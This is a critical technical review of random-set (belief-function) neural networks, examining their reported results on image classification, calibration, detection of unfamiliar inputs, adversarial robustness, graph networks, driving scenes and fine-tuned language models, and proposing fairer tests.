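| Backbone | Softmax | Random-set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, random start | 92.08 | 93.53 | +1.45 |
| ResNet50, pre-trained on ImageNet | 94.38 | 94.42 | +0.04 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 92.79 | 93.58 | +0.79 |
| VGG16 | 84.14 | 87.87 | +3.73 |
| Inception V3 | 76.89 | 78.24 | +1.35 |
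| EfficientNet-B2 | 90.02 | 92.10 | +2.08 |
| ViT-Base-16 (vision transformer) | 87.21 | 86.75 | −0.46 |

The random-set version lost accuracy on the vision transformer. With pre-trained ResNet50 weights, its advantage shrank from 1.45 points to 0.04, or four images in 10,000. Developers usually start from pre-trained weights when they can, so this result may be closer to what they would see. On ImageNet, however, the random-set network led the softmax network by 1.36 points with both using pre-trained weights.

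### Shared settings and weak baselines

Manchingal and colleagues gave every method the same main training settings and argued that tuning each one separately would be less fair. Shared settings prevent a method from winning because it trained longer. But a learning rate or augmentation scheme can help one method and hurt another, in which case the results partly reflect how well the settings suit each method.

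The clearest case is FSVI, which its designers developed for the smaller ResNet18 with stronger augmentation. Manchingal and colleagues found its results with ResNet50 unexpectedly low. They switched to the optimiser its designers recommended and added the recommended extra images, but it still reached only 80.29% on CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that both the backbone and the weaker augmentation may have contributed.

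The random-set network has its own settings, the penalty weights and the number of sets. Manchingal and colleagues show how its accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images varies with both, and use values at or near the best. They describe no similar search for the rival methods. If they chose the values from those plots, they used the test images to tune one of the methods they were comparing.

The baselines are also weaker than similar networks in other work. In Sulc's experiments, the ordinary evidential network and the ensemble reached 94.04% and 94.20% on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, which has less than half as many parameters as ResNet50. Both figures are higher than the random-set network's 93.53%. Manchingal and colleagues trained on 40,000 images instead of the usual 50,000, which probably explains part of the difference. A gain over an undertrained baseline may disappear when the baseline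 improves, as this one nearly did with pre-trained weights.

A stronger test would tune each method on validation images with the same number of trial runs, and use the test images only once.

### Calibration

A classifier is well calibrated if, among predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80% are right. The *expected calibration error*, for which lower values are better, is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy when predictions are grouped into bins by confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions.

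Manchingal and colleagues write that the random-set network has the lowest calibration error. This is true on MNIST (0.0029, against 0.0031 for the ensemble) and ImageNet (0.1416 against 0.1940). It is false on CIFAR-10, where the ensemble's error is 0.0482 and the random-set network's is 0.0484, though that difference is too small to matter in practice.

The size of the calibration error on CIFAR-10 matters more than the ranking. The random-set network misclassifies 6.47% of the test images, so its calibration error would be 0.0647 if it assigned full confidence to every prediction. Its actual calibration error is three quarters of that. Because the network's entropy on these images is very low, most of this error must come from overconfidence, with average confidence around 98% and accuracy of 93.5%.

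The ImageNet baseline looks faulty. The softmax network had an accuracy of 78.56% and a calibration error of 0.4004. Overconfidence can contribute no more than the error rate, 0.2144, so much of the calibration error must come from confidence that was too low. The network's entropy on familiar photographs was also more than twice that of the random-set network. This softmax network was underconfident, whereas Manchingal and colleagues criticise softmax networks for overconfidence. Its calibration score is a poor guide to how a well-trained softmax network would compare.

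### Unfamiliar images

Each trained network then received images from another collection. The table gives the AUROC in percent, where 50 is chance. The last column shows the best score among ENN, LB-BNN and FSVI.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Random-set | Softmax | Deep ensemble | Best of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) | 94.91 | 93.11 | 93.84 | 92.76 |
| CIFAR-10, scenes (Intel Image) | 97.39 | 87.75 | 94.25 | 85.67 |
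| MNIST, clothing | 93.89 | 83.77 | 92.30 | 92.79 |
| MNIST, Japanese characters | 96.75 | 94.46 | 95.81 | 95.94 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 60.38 | 54.28 | 55.37 | 54.67 |

The random-set network leads in every row, which is better evidence than any single gap. The gaps are hard to judge because the table does not show how much the AUROC changes when a network is retrained. Among Sulc's single networks, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 1.2 to 5.6 points. The 1.07-point lead over the ensemble on house numbers could easily be due to chance, while the 9.64-point lead over softmax on scenes is less likely to be.

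Networks may detect scene photographs partly by their sharpness rather than their content. CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide, and Manchingal and colleagues enlarged all images to 224 pixels, which makes the small ones blurry. The scene photographs start out larger, so they look sharper. All the methods could use this cue, so it does not explain why the random-set network did best.

ImageNet-O contains photographs from outside the thousand ImageNet classes, chosen because a trained classifier assigned them to one of those classes with high confidence. This puts softmax networks at a disadvantage, because the selection favours images that fool them. Even so, a score of 60.38 is not much better than chance. CIFAR-100 is also a hard test for a network trained on CIFAR-10, since the two collections look alike. The random-set network scored 88.01 on this test, but Manchingal and colleagues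 give no results on it for the other methods.

These scores use the entropy of the pignistic probabilities, but entropy can also be computed from the output of any softmax network. The credal width is more specific to belief functions. On average, it was far larger for house numbers and scenes than for CIFAR-10 images. Between ImageNet and ImageNet-O, however, it rose only from 0.238 to 0.272, about an eighth of a standard deviation. A vision transformer separated these two datasets better, with widths of 0.108 and 0.195.

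The digit network gave surprisingly small widths for photographs of clothing, although it was trained only on handwritten digits. Its average width for these photographs was 0.070, where complete ignorance would give 1, so for a typical shoe or shirt it gave a narrow range for the probability of some digit. Its average width for digits was smaller still, at 0.001. The width can therefore help to rank images, but its size does not measure how little the network knows.

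### Noise and rotation

On MNIST digits with added random noise, LB-BNN was the most accurate at low noise levels and the random-set network at high ones. At a noise level of 0.3, LB-BNN classified 95.26% of the digits correctly and the random-set network 85.36%. At 0.8, LB-BNN classified 24.55% correctly and the random-set network 38.05%. On digits rotated by a random angle, accuracy was 47.71% for the random-set network, 46.07% for LB-BNN and 45.86% for the softmax network.

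Manchingal and colleagues also show individual digits that the softmax network misclassifies with high confidence and the random-set network classifies correctly but with low confidence. For a rotated 8, the softmax network assigns 99.95% to 6, while the random-set network assigns 49.8% to 8. These examples illustrate the intended behaviour, but the reader cannot tell how often the opposite happened.

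### Accuracy that stays flat under attack

An *adversarial attack* makes small changes to an image that are chosen to cause a mistake. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates how the loss J changes with each pixel and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of J with respect to x)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is stronger because it takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. It keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. Manchingal and colleagues used ten steps of 1/255. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

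| Attack and network | ε = 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, softmax | 92.08 | 41.54 | 20.88 | 5.81 | 4.05 |
| FGSM, ENN | 91.55 | 62.29 | 42.64 | 16.39 | 11.20 |
| FGSM, random-set | 93.53 | 63.42 | 61.73 | 61.53 | 60.35 |
| PGD, softmax | 92.08 | 23.82 | 2.47 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD, ENN | 91.55 | 33.95 | 4.40 | 0.02 | 0 |
| PGD, random-set | 93.53 | 60.23 | 59.98 | 59.97 | 59.97 |

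Manchingal and colleagues claim "remarkable robustness" based on these figures, but it is odd that the smallest attack causes most of the accuracy loss. That attack changes each pixel by about one brightness level out of 256, which nobody would notice, yet it lowers the random-set network's accuracy by about 30 points. ENN does almost as well against FGSM at that size. Making the attack ten times as large lowers the random-set network's accuracy by only three more points under FGSM and hardly at all under PGD.

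The PGD results at ε = 0.05 are also less informative than they seem, because the attack takes ten steps of 1/255 and so can move a pixel by at most 0.039. Raising the limit from 0.04 to 0.05 therefore doesn't change the attack.

Manchingal and colleagues say accuracy stays flat because the network is so sure of many correct predictions that the loss and its gradient are zero. The sign of zero is zero, so the formula leaves such an image unchanged whatever the value of ε. In the conference paper, they say that the image "does not get perturbed". Manchingal's thesis keeps the zero-gradient explanation but replaces this statement with the claim that the network classifies images correctly despite perturbations. That claim is inconsistent with the explanation, because an image with a zero gradient is not perturbed.

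If the explanation is right, the experiment mostly measured how often the attack failed to run. A network is robust on an image if no change of up to ε leads to a wrong answer. An attack can prove that a network is not robust by finding a harmful change, but it can also miss one that exists. *Masked gradients* give the attacker no useful direction even though harmful changes are nearby.

High confidence alone would not stop these attacks, because the sign function turns even a tiny gradient into a full step. Manchingal and colleagues present a photograph of a horse as a very confident prediction, with a belief of 0.99992 in {horse}. The derivative of the cross-entropy term with respect to that output's raw score is the belief minus the target, or −0.00008, which is still not zero. Rounding or clipping can make the derivative exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid output rounds to exactly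 1 once its raw score passes about 17, and some software clips outputs close to 0 or 1 before taking logarithms, which removes the gradient beyond the clip. An attacker can avoid both problems by working with the raw scores.

The attack on the random-set network was also less direct. It aimed to increase the training loss, which averages over 30 sets and includes the mass penalties, but the predicted class depends on the pignistic probabilities. An attack designed for this network would aim to close the gap between the pignistic probabilities of the true class and the most probable wrong class.

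Several tests could decide between robustness and masked gradients.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Expected if the network is robust | Expected if gradients are masked |
|---|---|---|
| Count the images with a gradient of exactly zero | Few of the surviving images have one | Most of the surviving images have one |
| Attack the raw scores or the pignistic gap | Accuracy stays near 60% | Accuracy falls far below 60% |
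| Make the changes on a softmax network, then show the images to the random-set network | Accuracy stays near 60% or higher | Accuracy may fall below 60% |
| Search for harmful changes without gradients | Accuracy stays near 60% or higher | Accuracy may fall below 60% |
| Repeat the original attack with ε = 0.5 and enough steps | Accuracy falls to chance or below | Accuracy stays far above chance |

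The last test works because, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 can turn any image plain grey. No classifier can recognise a plain grey square, so an attack that leaves accuracy near 60% at that size must be failing. The transfer test in the third row needs little extra work because the images attacked using the softmax network already exist. It can only disprove robustness, since changes that make one network misclassify an image do not always work on another.

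The random-set network may still be robust on some of the images that survived the attack. Manchingal and colleagues also show two attacked MNIST digits that the softmax network misclassifies with 99% and 97% confidence, while the random-set network's confidence is 33% and 48%. Low confidence under attack would be useful if it were typical, but two examples are too few to show that it is.

### News articles and tweets

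On the BBC news articles, the random-set version of BERT classified 96.85% of test articles correctly, compared with 94.15% for the softmax version. These percentages would fit a test set of 445 articles, one fifth of the 2,225 in the collection. If that was the test set, the random-set version classified 431 articles correctly and the softmax version 419, a difference of 12.

Both versions then received tweets labelled with emotions, which belong to none of the news categories. The AUROC was 95.19 for the random-set version and 56.71 for softmax. Average entropy rose from 0.541 on news to 1.510 on tweets for the random-set version, and only from 0.027 to 0.059 for softmax.

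This is the largest AUROC gap in any of their tests, partly because the softmax version did so badly. It was almost certain about everything, even though tweets and news articles differ in length, vocabulary and style and should be easy to tell apart. The larger sets may not explain the improvement, because sigmoid outputs for the five single categories can also all be low at once. Manchingal and colleagues did not test a network with only those five outputs.

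### Random-set graph networks

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's features and those of its neighbours. In May 2026, Woodley and colleagues tested a random-set version on nine data sets. They hid the labels of some classes during training and measured whether nodes from those classes received higher uncertainty scores.

The table compares the random-set network with an ensemble of ordinary graph networks and with the best competing method of any kind, again as AUROC in percent. Where Woodley and colleagues list two scores for a method, the table uses the higher one.

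| Data set | Random-set | Ensemble | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon (Wikipedia pages) | 84.18 | 74.00 | 85.67 |
| Squirrel (Wikipedia pages) | 63.57 | 59.13 | 77.04 |
| ArXiv (papers by year) | 70.21 | 65.45 | 70.22 |
| Patents (by grant date) | 49.32 | 60.35 | 70.78 |
| Amazon-Ratings (products) | 51.05 | 51.36 | 52.82 |
| Roman Empire (words in an article) | 69.58 | 55.39 | 69.75 |
| Coauthor (researchers) | 85.72 | 95.30 | 96.38 |
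| Reddit2 (posts) | 67.38 | 72.09 | 91.13 |
| Cora (papers by topic) | 88.84 | 75.85 | 88.85 |

When each method is judged by its higher score, the random-set network beats the ensemble on five data sets and loses on four. It is never the best method, although it nearly ties for first on ArXiv, Roman Empire and Cora. Using the higher score favors some rivals. On Chameleon, for example, the winning method scores 85.67 and 48.97, and a user would not know in advance which score to trust. The random-set network's two scores are usually close together. If every method were judged by its first listed score, the random-set network would lead on Chameleon, ArXiv and Roman Empire.

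On Patents, however, it scored 49.32 and 42.14, at or below chance, while other methods reached about 70. A poor choice of sets cannot explain this, because the network had an output for every non-empty set of known classes. On Reddit2, a method that recalibrates an ordinary network's raw scores scored almost 24 points higher.

Woodley and colleagues found that the AUROC varied widely between configurations on Patents and Reddit2, and that the best configuration for detecting hidden classes was often not the most accurate one. This makes the method harder to use, because developers usually have no examples of the unknown classes to help them choose a configuration. Woodley and colleagues claim "superior uncertainty quantification capabilities" in the abstract, but write in the discussion that the method is not uniformly better.

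### Driving scenes

Woodley and colleagues compared the random-set network with a softmax network on the same backbone, using driving graphs from ROAD and nuScenes. They kept two classes from each dataset out of training. The nodes in these graphs are road users and other objects. The random-set network trained for 30 passes through the data on ROAD and 80 on nuScenes, while the softmax network trained for 20 and 60.

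| Measure | ROAD, softmax | ROAD, random-set | nuScenes, softmax | nuScenes, random-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known classes | 0.754 | 0.746 | 0.418 | 0.593 |
| Calibration error | 0.178 | 0.132 | 0.452 | 0.422 |
| Average log loss | 1.849 | 1.478 | 7.047 | 2.079 |
| AUROC, entropy | 0.425 | 0.662 | 0.463 | 0.500 |
| AUROC, credal width | – | 0.342 | – | 0.521 |

On ROAD, entropy from the random-set network detected the unknown classes moderately well, while entropy from the softmax network did worse than chance. Credal width, a measure of the network's ignorance, should have been higher on unknown classes than on known ones, but it averaged 0.017 on unknown classes and 0.094 on known ones. Woodley and colleagues nevertheless describe this result as evidence that belief spreads out on unseen classes.

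The nuScenes figures suggest that the random-set network learned nothing useful. Its log loss, the average of −ln p for the true class, is 2.079. This equals ln 8, the score a network would get by giving each of the eight classes a probability of 1/8. Equal probabilities would also give the reported Brier score, the squared error summed over the classes, of 0.875. They would give the reported AUROC of 0.500 too, because a constant score cannot rank anything. The calibration error of 0.422 is also consistent with this explanation. If unknown objects, about 7.7% of the total, count as errors, overall accuracy is 0.547, which is 0.422 above a constant confidence of 0.125.

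Since the predicted probabilities are all equal, the accuracy of 59.3% probably comes from always choosing the same common class. The masses were also invalid, because the average credal widths are above 2 and a difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1. The log loss is lower than with softmax because equal probabilities are penalized less than high probabilities on wrong classes. This improvement does not show that belief functions helped the network recognize the scenes.

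In a third test, Woodley and colleagues trained on ROAD and treated all nuScenes objects as unfamiliar. The AUROC for entropy was 0.001 for softmax and 0.053 for the random-set network, so both were almost always more certain about the nuScenes objects than about the ROAD ones. The random-set network's average entropy on the nuScenes objects was below one millionth, which contradicts the paper's statement that the network avoids the overconfidence collapse of softmax. The test is extreme, since the two collections describe objects with different numbers of features (37 and 10), but a safety system would need to raise an alarm in such a case.

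### Random-set language models

*Random-Set Large Language Models* tests the design on Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about seven billion parameters, and on the smaller Phi-2. All three models date from 2023 and are far weaker than current ones. The random-set and ordinary versions received the same fine-tuning, with five passes through the data.

One task, OBQA, has 500 multiple-choice science questions, each with a helpful fact. The other, CoQA, again uses the cosine similarity between the model's free-text answer and the reference as the score.

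| Model | OBQA accuracy (%), ordinary | OBQA accuracy (%), random-set | CoQA similarity, ordinary | CoQA similarity, random-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 83.20 | 89.60 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Mistral | 91.60 | 93.00 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Phi-2 | 87.60 | 91.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The random-set versions did better in all six comparisons, and Mistral's one-sentence summaries of news articles also improved, from 0.56 to 0.60. On OBQA, the gains are 32 questions for Llama 2, 21 for Phi-2 and 7 for Mistral. If the two versions' errors were independent, these gains would be about 3.0, 2.2 and 0.8 standard errors. The choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain Llama 2's gain, but Mistral's could be due to chance. Without repeated training runs, it is unclear how much of any gain would remain after retraining.

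Similarity is a loose measure of correctness. When asked whom Barack Obama had nominated, ordinary Llama 2 gave the reference answer, "John Brennan", and the random-set version added that Brennan was to be the next director of the CIA. Both are right, but the longer answer is less similar to the reference. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 in similarity may reflect such differences in style.

In a test of the uncertainty scores, Llama 2 received mismatched inputs. Each CoQA story came with a question about another story, and each OBQA question came with answer choices taken from elsewhere.

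| Score | CoQA, matched | CoQA, mismatched | OBQA, matched | OBQA, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ordinary | 0.39 ± 0.45 | 0.90 ± 0.80 | 0.75 ± 0.59 | 1.10 ± 0.93 |
| Credal width, random-set | 0.13 ± 0.13 | 0.28 ± 0.21 | 0.00 ± 0.04 | 0.02 ± 0.08 |

Credal width and ordinary entropy both rise on mismatched inputs. As a rough comparison in units of the typical standard deviation, credal width rises by 0.86 and entropy by 0.79 on CoQA, while on OBQA credal width rises by 0.32 and entropy by 0.45. Credal width therefore has no clear advantage over entropy, which every language model already provides.

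The OBQA result also casts doubt on whether the width measures ignorance. When the answer choices are random, usually none of them is right, so uncertainty should be very high. But the average width was only 0.02, which indicates almost no ignorance.

The paper presents these scores as a way to detect hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as true. Mismatched inputs are only a stand-in for that problem. On ordinary OBQA questions, the experimenters saw no real difference in entropy between right and wrong answers for either version, but they report that credal width separated the two to some extent. They chose not to compare their scores with other methods for language models because most of these change the prompt, need several runs or work as add-ons to a finished model. Those differences affect the resources a method needs, but the methods could still be compared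 on how well they flag wrong answers.

### Replications and comparisons from 2026

No independent team appears to have published a replication of the random-set image results by early December 2026. Fabio Cuzzolin, who supervised Manchingal's doctoral work, is an author of the image, graph and language-model papers. The graph paper has the most direct comparison from 2026 with credal and ensemble methods, and its results are the most mixed of the three.

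Other recent work obtains credal sets from several ordinary networks instead of one network with set outputs. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) train each member of an ensemble on a different share of the hardest examples. With batches of 128 images, five members would learn from the 64, 80, 96, 112 and 128 images with the highest loss. For a new image, the interval for each class runs from the lowest to the highest probability the members give it. If their probabilities for cat range from 0.5 to 0.9, the interval is [0.5, 0.9].

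Wang and colleagues argue that members of an ordinary ensemble differ only in their random starting points, so their disagreement may mostly reflect chance in training. Members trained with different emphasis on hard examples should disagree more where a change in the data would matter. Wang and colleagues report better detection of unfamiliar images than a standard ensemble and earlier credal methods, and better results when a medical classifier is allowed to decline to answer. Two of them, Wang and Cuzzolin, also worked on the random-set image network. The credal methods they set out to improve on all use ensembles, so their results do not show how a random-set network would compare.

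*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) compares credal methods, taking nearly all of them from one software library, probly, and training the underlying networks with the same settings. One method's credal set consists of every weighted average of the outputs of ten networks. Using common software makes the comparison easier to repeat, though shared settings can still favour some methods.

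Ensembles of this kind need several networks, so a random-set network could be worth using even if it ranked inputs slightly less well. To compare them, an independent team could train both kinds of model from the same pre-trained backbone, tune each with the same amount of computation, and retrain them several times. The team would also have to report AUROC separately for credal width and entropy, and include a network with only single-class sigmoid outputs to show whether the larger sets help.
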